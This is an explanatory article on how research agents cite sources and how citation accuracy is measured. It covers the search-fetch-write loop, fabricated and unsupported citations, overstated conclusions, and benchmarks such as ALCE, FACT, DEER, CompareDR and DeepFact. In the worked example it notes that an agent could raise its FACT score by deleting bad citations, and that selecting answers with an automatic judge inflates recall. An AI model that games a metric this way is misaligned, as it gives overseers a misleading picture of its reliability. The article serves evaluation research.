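# Citation accuracy and source synthesis in language models that do research

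## How a research agent writes a cited report, and how a citation can fail

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, using patterns it learned from a large body of writing. By early 2023, companies were offering products, such as Bing Chat and perplexity.ai, that used a language model to write answers based on web search results, with citations. Newer systems can spend many minutes searching and reading before they write a long report. Citation accuracy is the extent to which the cited sources exist, have working links, and support the claims beside them. Source synthesis means drawing one conclusion from many sources, and it can go wrong even when every citation is accurate.

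A citation lets a reader check a claim without trusting whoever wrote it. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, call this verifiability, a term they took from Wikipedia, whose content policy requires sources that fully support each statement. They measure it with citation recall, the share of a system's statements about the outside world that its citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that help to support their own statements. A system should score 100% on both. Verifiability matters more for a language model than for a known human author, because a model writes false sentences as smoothly as true ones.

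A claim can match its cited source and still be false, because the source itself can be wrong. For this reason, *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes accurate citation from truth. For example, if a newspaper misprints a date and a report repeats it with a link to the newspaper, the report has cited its source accurately but still gives the wrong date.

### Memory, search and research

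A model without a search tool answers from its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. When a user asks it for references, it generates them as it does any other text, without looking them up. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, calls this kind of attribution parametric and contrasts it with methods that draw on outside documents.

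A search-augmented model searches the web to answer a question, usually in one turn. The search results are in its context while it writes, so it can copy a title or web address that a model working from memory would have to recall. A deep research agent searches and reads over many steps, then writes a long report with citations. The boundary between the two is not sharp. OpenAI's developer guide *Web search* covers using the same tool to look up a single fact and to answer questions that need several sources. For the latter, it recommends a model that can refine its searches as it reads, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Deep research*, the company's older dedicated models, o3-deep-research and o4-mini-deep-research, can work through hundreds of sources and take tens of minutes.

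### The agent's loop

*Deep Research*, a 2025 survey of such agents, divides the work into planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce it further, to three actions: search the web, fetch a page, stop. A search returns the top *k* results, each with a title, a URL (web address) and a snippet, which is a short extract of the page. A fetch returns the content of one page. What the agent collects forms an evidence pool *D*, and the report *r* depends on the question *q* and on that pool:

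*r* = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*q*, *D*)

The θ stands for the model's parameters, so the report also depends on what the model learned in training. The formula allows the model to use this to fill gaps in *D*.

Suppose a user asks whether street trees cool towns in summer. The best source is a fictional paper by Lindqvist and Hale, "Street Trees and Afternoon Heat in Three Towns" (2019). They measured air temperature in July. In the afternoon, streets with trees were on average 2 °C cooler than streets without. At night they found no difference.

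The agent may start by making the question more specific. OpenAI explains that in ChatGPT, an intermediate model asks the user for missing details and rewrites the request as a longer prompt before the research begins. The agent then turns the question into a search query. The wording of the query affects the results, so "benefits of street trees" will bring up different pages from "street trees air temperature measurements".

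The search returns snippets. In *DeepPlanner* (2025), a research agent, the search tool returns a ranked list of ten results. Suppose the snippet for the tree paper reads "streets with trees were on average 2 °C cooler". It leaves out the time of day, so an agent that writes from the snippet alone will miss what the paper says about nights. Yu and colleagues call this surface-level skimming and count it among the typical errors of search agents.

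A more careful agent opens the page. OpenAI's tool has separate actions for opening a page and finding text within it. The browsing tool in *DeepPlanner* reads a page in segments, decides along the way whether to continue, and returns extracts instead of the whole text. Opening a page does not guarantee that its content reaches the model. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studies why AI search engines leave some pages uncited, describes several obstacles. The site may block access, a script may fail to load the text, the text may be hard to find among menus, or the system may cut the page to fit the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. If the cut falls just before the night temperatures, the model never receives them, even though the agent opened the right paper.

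After reading a few dozen pages, the agent needs notes. The simple agent in *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) can summarise its own history, keeping what the model selects as important, and then work from the summary. *DAGent* (2026) instructs its agent to maintain a "fact sheet" of key facts, figures and dates with their sources. Keeping each fact with its source is sensible because a summary can easily separate them. For example, a summary might shorten "2 °C cooler, July afternoons, three towns, Lindqvist and Hale" to "trees cool streets by 2 °C", losing the source and the qualifications before the agent starts drafting.

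An agent can start drafting before it finishes its research. The agent in *Deep Research Comparator* can write and revise a draft between searches, and *DAGent* requires a review before the final answer, with more searching if the evidence for any item looks weak. The finished report usually cites only some of the pages the agent consulted. OpenAI, for example, gives developers a full list of the URLs the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. Some systems also divide the work among several agents. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a system in which a lead agent, or orchestrator, sends out search agents and a separate agent handles citations.

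### Three ways of attaching sources

Many systems cite while they write. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) defines this as producing text and citation markers together in a single step. The model writes from left to right and chooses each marker based on the text so far and any evidence it has retrieved. Because the marker is generated like the words around it, the model can get it wrong in the same way.

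Software can prevent some citation errors. Nous Research's *Grounded Citations* describes a method in which a script keeps the list that links each citation number to a URL. The model writes only numbers that the script has given it, so it never has to produce a URL from memory. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that splits documents into sentences and converts the model's citations into pointers to exact places in those documents. Anthropic guarantees that these pointers are valid, which rules out an invented document, but the cited sentence may still not support the claim.

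Another approach reverses the order: choose the evidence, then write only from it. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, break the writing into three steps:

1. The model copies out relevant passages word for word. In the version that works by prompting, software looks for each passage in the source documents and drops any that it cannot find.
2. The model groups the passages into ordered clusters, one cluster for each sentence to come.
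3. The model writes one sentence at a time. For sentence *i*+1 it receives the cluster *C*<sub>*i*+1</sub> and all the sentences so far, and looks for the most probable continuation, the one that maximises *p*(*s*<sub>*i*+1</sub> | *s*<sub>1:*i*</sub>, *C*<sub>*i*+1</sub>).

The passages in the cluster then serve as the citation. A reader has only a phrase or two to check, whereas an ordinary citation might point to a forty-page document. The model can still claim more than the passages support, but this is easier to see.

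The remaining option is to write first and find sources afterwards. In the mildest form, the model already has the documents and only matches them to the text afterwards. Cohere's *RAG Citations* lets developers choose between a "fast" mode, which inserts citations as the answer is generated, and an "accurate" mode, which finishes the answer and then maps citations onto segments of it. *C$^2$-Cite* (2026) notes that some methods instead trace sources through signals inside the model, such as attention patterns.

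Gao and colleagues go further and run a new web search for each point in a finished text. In their example, a model has written that a sleeper's nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes. The system turns this into a question, finds an article that gives the interval as about two hours, detects the disagreement and corrects the sentence. Without that last step the method would be risky, because a search that starts from a claim tends to find pages that resemble it. Even a page that agrees with the claim shows only that someone else has written the same thing, and the model may have got it from a different source.

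### What it means for a source to support a claim

A source entails a claim when anyone who accepts the source must accept the claim. Entailment requires more than a shared topic. For example, the tree paper entails that shaded streets in three towns were cooler on July afternoons, but nothing about electricity bills.

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, turn a similar idea into a practical test. A source P backs a sentence s if an ordinary hearer would agree to "According to P, s". The wording need not match, so a paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth (February 1943) and the release date of his first solo album (November 1968) backs the claim that he was 25 when it came out, even if the paragraph never mentions the number 25. A less clear case is a source that gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes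 for three films. These add up to 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the reader knows that these three films are the trilogy and assumes that all the times refer to the cinema versions.

Checking a long report this way by hand is slow, so researchers often use a model judge, a language model that receives a claim and a source and decides whether the source supports the claim. The judge can misread either one. It also has only the text passed to it, so a badly extracted page can make a sound citation look like a failure.

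### How a citation can fail

A correct sentence in the report on street trees would be: "On July afternoons, streets with trees in three towns were on average 2 °C cooler than streets without (Lindqvist and Hale, 2019)." Small changes to this sentence produce the common failures, listed here roughly in order of how hard they are to notice.

If the report instead cites "Lindqvist and Hale (2021), 'Canopy Cover and Heat in Small Towns'", a paper nobody wrote, the reference is fabricated. It looks plausible because the claim is still true and Lindqvist and Hale work in the right field, but a search for the title exposes the fabrication.

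Wrong bibliographic details are a milder fault. The report names the right paper but gives the wrong year or adds an extra author. A reader will probably still find the paper and may not notice the error. The boundary between this and fabrication is unclear, because a reference with enough wrong details no longer identifies any particular work.

The reference may also be correct but have a broken link. The link may be a stale URL, which worked until the journal moved its website, or a hallucinated URL, which the model pieced together to look like the journal's other addresses. Both can produce the same error page. An archived copy shows that the page once existed. If there is no archived copy, the page probably never existed, though no archive holds the whole web.

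A search or a click reveals all of these, but finding an unsupported citation requires reading the source. If "on July afternoons" were changed to "on July nights", the paper would still exist, the link would open, and the topic and number would match, but the claim would contradict what the researchers found. Support can also be partial. If the sentence continued "and households there used less electricity", the paper would support only the first half. Liu and colleagues grade each citation as giving full, partial or no support, and they allow for sources that jointly support a sentence. In their example, one page links cycling to better cardiovascular health and another links it to lower cholesterol, so together they fully support a sentence that mentions both.

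A report can also leave out a citation that a sentence needs. The reader then has no source to check, and the gap is easy to overlook in a paragraph full of other citations. Which sentences need a source is debatable. Liu and colleagues take the strict view that every generated statement about the world does, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may be new to another and the system may be wrong. It can also be unclear what a citation covers, since a marker after two statements might apply to both or only to the last.

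The hardest failure to catch is smoothing, which means stating a conclusion more firmly or more broadly than the cited sources, taken together, allow. Suppose the body of a report gives a finding correctly, with a correct citation, but the closing paragraph reads, "Planting street trees cools towns in summer." If the evidence came from July afternoons in three towns, it doesn't show that trees cool towns in general, or that they do so all summer, nights included. If it came from comparing existing streets, it also doesn't show that planting new trees would cool a street, because the streets with trees may have differed in other ways, such as width or traffic. A smoothed conclusion often has no citation of its own, so a check that goes through the report one citation at a time will miss it. To catch it, a reader has to compare the conclusion with all the evidence, including any study that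 found no cooling and was left out of the closing paragraph.

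## How citation accuracy is measured

Most published measurements of citation accuracy check a report one citation at a time. Researchers split the report into statements, decide which statements need a citation, pair each one with its sources, fetch the sources, and judge whether they support it. Different researchers make different choices at each step, and these choices can change the score a great deal. In *LongCite*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) graded one model's answers in three ways. The model's overall citation score was 82.6 out of 100 with human graders, 67.4 with GPT-4o as the judge, and 42.0 with an older automatic method.

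### From a report to a list of verdicts

The older method comes from ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), a benchmark, or standard test, for grading citations without human help. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced it. (This is a different Gao from the one behind *RARR*.)

ALCE treats each sentence of an answer as one statement. The street tree paper supports only the first half of the sentence that credits tree-lined streets with both cooler July afternoons and lower electricity use. That sentence counts as one failure if it is scored as a single statement, but as one success and one failure if each half is scored separately. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses much smaller units than ALCE, dividing text into claims that each make a single checkable point. Its reference annotation has about seven claims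 per paragraph.

The next step is to decide which statements need a source. Liu and colleagues required one for every statement about the world. Gao, Yen and colleagues found that almost every sentence in their models' answers needed a citation, so they counted them all. Zhang and colleagues exempt sentences that only introduce or connect, such as "The proposed method has the following advantages:", and sentences that summarize or reason from earlier parts of the answer. They give every exempt sentence full marks. This is reasonable for a plain summary, but "Planting street trees cools towns in summer", placed at the end of the report without a citation, could also get full marks as a summary even though it overstates the evidence.

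Matching a statement to its sources is easy when a citation marker follows each sentence and hard when one marker closes a whole paragraph. Retrieving the sources was easy with ALCE because its questions came with fixed collections of text, including a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia divided into 100-word passages, so a source could not change or disappear. Deep research agents cite the live web, so the grader has to download each page again.

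The last step is to decide whether the cited source supports the claim. ALCE uses TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter model trained specifically to decide whether one text entails another. More recent methods use general-purpose models such as GPT-4o or GPT-5-mini, with instructions on what counts as support.

### Recall, precision and their harmonic mean

Let *s*<sub>i</sub> be a statement and *C*<sub>i</sub> the set of passages it cites. Let φ(*a*, *b*) be 1 if the judge finds that text *a* entails text *b*, and 0 if not. ALCE scores the recall of each statement as follows:

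recall(*s*<sub>i</sub>) = 1 if *C*<sub>i</sub> is not empty and φ(all passages in *C*<sub>i</sub> joined together, *s*<sub>i</sub>) = 1; otherwise 0

The citation recall *R* of an answer is the average of its statements' recall scores. Joining the passages before the check lets two sources together support a statement.

Precision looks at each citation separately. In ALCE a citation *c* is irrelevant to *s*<sub>i</sub> if two things are true:

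- φ(*c*, *s*<sub>i</sub>) = 0, so the passage does not support the statement by itself;
- φ(the other passages in *C*<sub>i</sub>, *s*<sub>i</sub>) = 1, so the statement loses nothing without it.

Suppose a sentence about afternoon temperatures cites Lindqvist and Hale's paper and a city brochure on planting trees. The paper supports the sentence on its own and the brochure adds nothing, so the brochure is irrelevant and only the citation to the paper counts. If the sentence cited a second temperature study with the same result instead of the brochure, both citations would count. Gao, Yen and colleagues chose not to penalize this redundancy because human writers often add sources to strengthen an important claim, such as medical advice.

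The second condition makes sense only if the full set of passages supports the statement. ALCE therefore gives a citation a precision of 1 only when its statement has a recall of 1. As a result, a source that supports most of a sentence scores 0 if the rest of the sentence has no support. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes another odd case, in which one source supports a whole sentence and a second supports only part of it. ALCE treats the second source as irrelevant because it does not support the whole sentence by itself and the first source does, although a careful human author might well have cited it.

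The two measures are often combined in their harmonic mean, known as F1:

F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*)

Here *P* is citation precision. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. An answer with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 18%, while the ordinary average would be 55%.

Zhang and colleagues kept these measures but changed how they are scored. They replaced TRUE with GPT-4o as the judge. A statement with partial support gets a recall of 0.5 instead of 0, and a citation counts towards precision if it supports at least part of its statement. They also added citation length, the average size of the cited extracts, because a model could otherwise get a high score by citing the entire document after every sentence. GPT-4o's own citations averaged 220 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), or about six sentences, so a reader still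 has to do some searching to find the supporting text.

Changing the precision rule alone can have a large effect on a system's score. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) compares ALCE with a revised metric on the same systems. For gpt-3.5-turbo, precision was 39.5% under ALCE and 72.3% under the revised metric, while recall rose only from 23.7% to 26.1%.

Neither measure assesses the quality of the answer itself. When Gao, Yen and colleagues returned the top search result word for word and cited it as its own source, the citation scores were almost perfect. ALCE therefore also grades fluency and correctness, and a system with excellent citation scores is worth checking to see whether it copied its sources.

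### FACT and the number of useful citations

ALCE's questions call for answers of a few sentences, whereas *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) grades whole reports. Its 100 research tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, come from 22 fields. It grades the quality of the writing separately from the citations, which it grades with a method called FACT (Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness). Du and colleagues presented the benchmark at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, and Yu and colleagues were still using FACT in October of that year.

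In FACT, a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracts each cited statement from the report along with the URL it cites. If several statements with the same URL express exactly the same fact, the judge keeps only one. A tool then downloads the text of each cited page, and the judge labels each statement "support" or "not support" depending on whether the text gives enough evidence for it.

For a task *t*, let *N*<sub>u,t</sub> be the number of different pairs and *N*<sub>s,t</sub> the number that the judge accepts. The accuracy for the task is

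Acc<sub>t</sub> = *N*<sub>s,t</sub> / *N*<sub>u,t</sub>, or 0 if the report contains no pairs

Citation accuracy is the average of Acc<sub>t</sub> over all tasks. Effective citations is the average of *N*<sub>s,t</sub>, the number of supported pairs in each report, over all tasks.

Because FACT averages over tasks, a short report counts as much as a long one. If an agent gets one of two pairs right in one report and 90 of 100 in another, its citation accuracy is 70%, although 89% of all its pairs are right.

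### A worked example

Suppose the street tree report contains ten statements that need a citation. Eight have at least one, and these eight cite twelve sources in total. Assume for now that every source either fully supports its statement or does not support it at all.

| Statements | Citations | Citations that support the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 4 (one each) | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
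| 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 and 10 | none | none |
| Total | 12 | 9 |

Six of the ten statements have full support and nine of the twelve pairs hold, which gives these scores:

- citation recall: 6/10 = 60%
- citation precision: 9/12 = 75%
- F1: 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 67%
- FACT citation accuracy: 9/12 = 75%, with 9 effective citations

Statements 9 and 10 lower recall but don't affect FACT accuracy, because they have no URL and so never form a pair. If the report had thirty uncited statements instead of two, recall would drop to 6/38, or 16%, and FACT accuracy would still be 75%. An agent could even raise its FACT accuracy to 9/9, or 100%, by deleting the three bad citations and leaving statements 7 and 8 without a source. Recall would stay at 60%. This is one reason published scores differ so much, since the same report can score 60% in one paper and 75% in another.

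The methods differ further when a source supports only part of a statement. Suppose the single source for statement 7 supports half of it. ALCE's figures stay the same. Under the LongCite rules, recall rises to 6.5/10 (65%), precision to 10/12 (83%) and F1 to about 73%. FACT has no verdict for partial support, so its score depends on how the judge extracted the statement. If the judge split the sentence in two, ten of thirteen pairs are supported (77%). If it kept the sentence whole, it will probably reject the pair, and the score remains 75%.

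FACT can also misjudge joint support. The judge checks one page at a time, so a sentence that needs two pages together may fail against both unless the judge has split it first.

### The published FACT scores

Du and colleagues collected reports from four deep research agents and twelve search-augmented models in April and May 2025. The table gives the results for all four agents and seven of the search-augmented models.

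| System | Collected (2025) | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deep research agents** | | | |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 1–29 April | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 27–29 April | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 27–29 April | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 1 April–8 May | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| **Search-augmented models** | | | |
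| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12–13 May | 94.0% | 9.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12–13 May | 93.7% | 32.5 |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 11–12 May | 88.4% | 4.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11–12 May | 87.8% | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12–13 May | 81.8% | 32.9 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 11–12 May | 78.7% | 14.7 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 11–12 May | 39.4% | 8.4 |

These systems are now more than a year and a half old, so the table is of little use for judging current models, but it still shows why accuracy should be considered together with the number of supported citations. GPT-4o Search Preview was more accurate than three of the four agents but had fewer than five supported citations per report. Gemini's agent had over twenty times as many, but it also made more errors. Dividing its 111 supported citations by its accuracy of 0.814 gives about 137 pairs per report, of which about 25 failed. The same calculation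 for Perplexity's agent gives about 35 pairs and three failures. These figures are rough because the published accuracy is an average of per-task ratios. A reader who wants broad coverage and plans to check the important claims might still prefer Gemini's report.

The 39.4% for Sonar Reasoning Pro is harder to interpret because a report without any pairs scores 0 for its task. A low average can therefore come from bad citations, missing ones, or both.

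### Checking claims that have no citation of their own

A paragraph often cites a source once and then keeps discussing it. A report might read, "Lindqvist and Hale compared streets in three towns [1]. The difference was largest in the afternoon. At night it disappeared." Only the first sentence has a citation marker, so a method that uses markers to find claims checks the description of the study but misses both findings.

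Han and colleagues try to recover the missing links. DEER, their benchmark, has 50 report-writing tasks in 13 subject areas. For each sentence *s*<sub>i</sub>, a model identifies the earlier sentences whose meaning it depends on, *R*(*s*<sub>i</sub>). The sentence then inherits their citations:

*V*(*s*<sub>i</sub>) = *C*(*s*<sub>i</sub>) ∪ the citations *C*(*s*<sub>k</sub>) of every sentence *k* in *R*(*s*<sub>i</sub>)

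*C*(*s*<sub>i</sub>) is the set of the sentence's own citations, and *V*(*s*<sub>i</sub>) is everything the judge should check the sentence against. In the example, "At night it disappeared" has no citation of its own but inherits [1], so the judge can compare it with that paper. The inherited citation may come from a much earlier section.

DEER sorts claims into six types. Type A has a citation in the sentence. Types B and C have none, but their support appears elsewhere in the report. The other three types cover claims that are structural, that nobody could verify, or that have no identifiable support. The judge checks only types A, B and C against sources. This covers much more of a report than FACT does, but DEER still doesn't fact-check a confident claim that has no source anywhere in the report.

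Sorting claims by type is also the least reliable step. GPT-5-mini found 92% of the claims in the reference annotation, but its F1 for assigning them to the right type was only 69%. Many errors therefore probably arise before anyone opens a source, in deciding what type of claim a sentence makes and whether it needs checking.

DEER combines its results into scores out of ten, so these scores are not directly comparable with FACT percentages. On information integrity, which includes whether claims are accurate and whether citations support them, GPT-5 scored 2.11 with reasoning alone and 5.63 with web search added. OpenAI's deep research agent scored highest at 7.14, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with search at 7.03.

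When a sentence inherits its citations from an earlier one, the model may link it to the wrong predecessor. The judge then compares a sound claim with an unrelated page and rejects it. The judge can also wrongly accept a claim, because a sentence may inherit five sources, any of which might appear to support it, including a page that no reader would have connected with it. This risk is greatest for a closing sentence that depends on the whole report, since it inherits every source.

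### Whether a source supports a claim, and whether the claim is true

A claim can match its cited source and still be wrong. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses separate verdicts for the citation and the fact. The judge may use only the sources cited in the report for the citation verdict, but may also use pages from a new search for the factual verdict. Each verdict can be "supported", "partial", "contradicted" or "insufficient material", and the citation verdict can also be "not cited". The judge settles the citation verdict before doing any supplementary search, so pages found later cannot change it.

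A false claim and a bad citation need different repairs. If a report correctly states that shaded streets were cooler in July but cites a paper about electricity prices, the claim needs a better source. If it repeats a misprinted date from the newspaper it cites, the citation is accurate but the date should be removed. An editor could not tell from a single label such as "unsupported" which repair to make.

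One case in CompareDR concerns ways of removing alcohol from wine. A report by Gemini's research agent described a process called the spinning cone column, gave its operating temperatures, and cited a study of GoLo, a different technology with different operating conditions. The check found that the citation did not support the description, but did not establish whether the temperatures were correct. The judge lowered the report's score on one evidence criterion from 4 to 3 out of 5.

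CompareDR is more recent than most of the work in this area and covers 360 reports from nine newer systems. Its evidence scores, which reflect the quality of sources and how well they support the claims, ranged from 39.6 out of 100 for Qwen 3.8 Max to 86.1 for ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6. These scores are ratings, so 86.1 does not mean that 86% of the citations were accurate. The judge verifies only claims that could affect its assessment, which keeps the cost down but makes the method unsuitable for estimating how many citations in a report are wrong.

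### When the judge reads the wrong text

All these methods assume that the judge reads what the agent read. On the live web this is often untrue.

A paywall may leave the judge with only an abstract. If the abstract of the tree paper mentions afternoons but not nights, a correct sentence about nights will look unsupported. FACT has only two verdicts, so an unreadable page will most likely count as a failure. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise in ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of research questions in computer science. Its judge normally works from excerpts of the sources, but if only a title is available, for example for copyright reasons, the citation can get half credit. Systems that return only titles therefore score lower even if all their citations are sound.

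Wu and colleagues told their judge that failure to obtain a source does not contradict a claim. Their audit still found cases where the judge treated an inaccessible source as a reason for a lower score, and others where it confused publication years. The instruction evidently did not fully prevent the judge from penalizing inaccessible sources. Removing unreadable sources from the calculation and reporting their number separately would be safer.

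Pages also change. If a grader downloads a news article a month after the agent read it, the sentence that supported the claim may be gone. An update could also add support that the page lacked when the agent read it, which would make a bad citation look good. Saving the text when the agent reads it would solve this, but an outside researcher who tests a commercial product usually has only the finished report and its links.

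Truncation is a less obvious problem. ALCE joins all the passages cited for a statement, and *ALiiCE* gives a case where the joined text was too long for the judge. The end of the evidence can then be cut off before the judge reads it. Han and colleagues' tests of GPT-5-mini suggest that a judge is less accurate when it sees less text. When the model checked twenty claims at a time without retrieval, its F1 was 91.6%, at $3.46 per thousand claims. Adding retrieval, which presumably gave it only selected passages to read, reduced the cost to $0.95 and the F1 to 87.3%. With ten claims at a time, the F1 fell more, from 90.9% to 83.1%.

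Short extracts can lower citation scores even when they contain the right sentence. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave lower citation scores than people did because the extracts contained expressions such as "he" or "our method". Human graders can often work out what these refer to, but GPT-4o could not always do so from the extract alone.

### How far to trust the graders

Researchers test a judge's reliability by comparing its verdicts with human ones. ALCE's automatic method agreed well with human judges, matching their verdicts on recall for 85.1% of statements and on precision for 77.6% of citations. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.70 for recall and 0.53 for precision.

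An automatic judge can overstate citation recall when it also selects the answers. In the same study, Gao, Yen and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On one set of questions, this selection raised automatic recall from 75.3% to 83.9%, but recall as graded by humans rose only from 74.7% to 79.3%. About half the apparent gain therefore came from choosing answers that the automatic judge overrated. The same could happen to any system trained or selected with the judge that later grades it.

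When Zhang and colleagues applied ALCE to answers about long documents, its accuracy fell to 64.7% in judging recall (kappa 0.25) and 47.4% in judging precision (kappa 0.15). On the same 1,064 statements and 909 citations, GPT-4o reached 75.0% for recall and 88.8% for precision. Human graders and GPT-4o both ranked the smaller of two LongCite models first, while ALCE ranked the larger one first. A judge's measured reliability may therefore not hold for text very different from the text it was tested on.

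For FACT, Du and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with human graders on 100 pairs. It matched 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts. Errors at these rates would barely change an average, so a true accuracy of 80% would be measured as about 78%. But 100 pairs is a small sample for sixteen systems, and a judge that is accurate on average could still be poor at reading the pages that one system tends to cite.

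The same paper includes a much larger check of overall report quality, which is easy to confuse with this one. More than 70 annotators spent 225 hours grading reports from four agents on the 50 Chinese tasks, and the automatic quality score matched their preferences in 71.3% of comparisons. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses the same 200 Chinese reports and their human grades to test other judges. Neither test measures whether a judge can recognise an unsupported citation.

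Many benchmarks validate their automatic judge by asking experts which of two reports they prefer, then reporting how often the automatic score agrees. Hwang and colleagues examined this practice by having five annotators rank reports from six systems. The annotators agreed with each other in 55.0% of cases, and the automatic score agreed with them in 51.6%. Agreement was better for the average ranking of systems than for individual reports, where the rank correlation was only 0.25. Hwang and colleagues conclude that overall preferences are suitable for comparing systems, but that validating a citation measure requires asking experts about citations.

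CompareDR's results fit this advice. Its evaluator matched a human reviewer's overall preference in 69 of 80 pairs of reports. It matched the reviewer's preference on evidence in 58.75% of pairs, the lowest of the five dimensions. Without the results of source verification, the evaluator still matched the overall preference in 69 pairs. One reviewer supplied all 80 preferences, so some of the disagreement may reflect that person's taste. Still, people seem to choose between long reports mostly for reasons other than evidence, which would make overall preference a weak test of citation checking.

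Human verdicts are less reliable than these comparisons assume. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in research reports on questions from their own fields. Each specialist proposed six questions, then chose the three reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. Some were narrow claims that the researchers had confirmed against their sources, and others contained a planted error, such as a misattributed citation, a reversed cause and effect, or a missing qualification. The specialists knew there would be hidden tests and that their full payment depended on them.

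The specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Four in five of the claims contained a planted error, so even if the specialists had accepted every sound claim, they would have caught only about half of the errors. These cases were deliberately difficult, and people checking a simple statistic against a page would surely do better. But long reports contain many claims this difficult, and according to Huang and colleagues a single one can take hours to verify.

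Their remedy is to let a benchmark's answers change. A model called the challenger checks each claim and must submit evidence if it disagrees with the current answer. An auditor compares this evidence with the existing justification, and if the new case is stronger, the answer changes before scoring. After four rounds with increasingly capable challengers, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims had risen to 90.9%. Part of the gain may come from simply looking at the same claims again. Still, people are plausibly better at choosing between two documented arguments than at searching the literature for errors on their own, and a team checking an important report could organise its work the same way.

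In *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues argue that checking a report only against its bibliography misses claims without citations and treats support from a text as if it were scientific consensus. Their verification agent reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents beyond the cited sources, and asks follow-up questions about details that its summaries left out. On their benchmark, it was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE, an earlier fact-checking method, and 14.3 points more accurate than GPT Researcher, a general research agent they had adapted for the task. The comparison is somewhat circular, because verification agents helped revise the answers against which they were later scored. However, the agent also did well on other factuality datasets, which makes it less likely that its advantage is due only to how the benchmark was built.

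## References to works that do not exist

A grader can compare a claim with its source only if the source exists. Language models sometimes cite works that do not exist, especially when they answer from memory without a search tool. Researchers have also found thousands of such references in published papers.

### How a model writes a reference from memory

Take the invented paper from the street tree example, "Lindqvist and Hale (2021), 'Canopy Cover and Heat in Small Towns'". If a user asks for a source on trees and temperature, a model could arrive at it like this:

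1. It starts with the authors. Lindqvist and Hale's names often appear near text on this subject, so they are a likely choice.
2. It continues with a title that suits the subject and the authors. "Canopy", "heat" and "towns" are all likely words, and the title of the real paper is only one of many likely combinations.
3. It adds a journal that publishes such work and a year in which the two were active.
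4. It ends with a DOI (digital object identifier), the permanent code that a publisher assigns to a paper. Many papers from one publisher share the beginning of the code, so the model can get that part right. The rest follows no obvious pattern, and the model has to guess it unless it has memorized it.

For a request *q*, authors *a*, title *t*, journal and year *j*, and identifier *d*, the probability of the whole reference is

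*p*(*a*, *t*, *j*, *d* | *q*) = *p*(*a* | *q*) × *p*(*t* | *q*, *a*) × *p*(*j* | *q*, *a*, *t*) × *p*(*d* | *q*, *a*, *t*, *j*)

Each factor measures how well a piece fits the text before it, not whether the work exists, and the model doesn't look anything up as it writes.

Invented references often combine details from real works. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for papers on RFM analysis, a marketing technique, and the model listed a 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others. The journal is real, and so are researchers called Chitturi and Raghunathan, but the article does not exist. Naddaf and Quill (2026) describe a similar fake from clinical psychology in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature*. The listed first author had published on the topic, the listed co-authors had worked with the first author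 before, and the DOI began like others from the same journal but did not resolve.

A model can also remember a real paper imperfectly. In another of Niimi's examples, GPT-4.1 gave the right title, year and first author for a machine learning paper but made up the other authors. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) tested several models, working from memory, on 50 computer science topics and found that the author list was the least accurate part of the reference for every model.

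### Why models guess

A model could avoid inventing a reference by saying that it doesn't know a suitable paper. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models often don't do this, starting with pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text.

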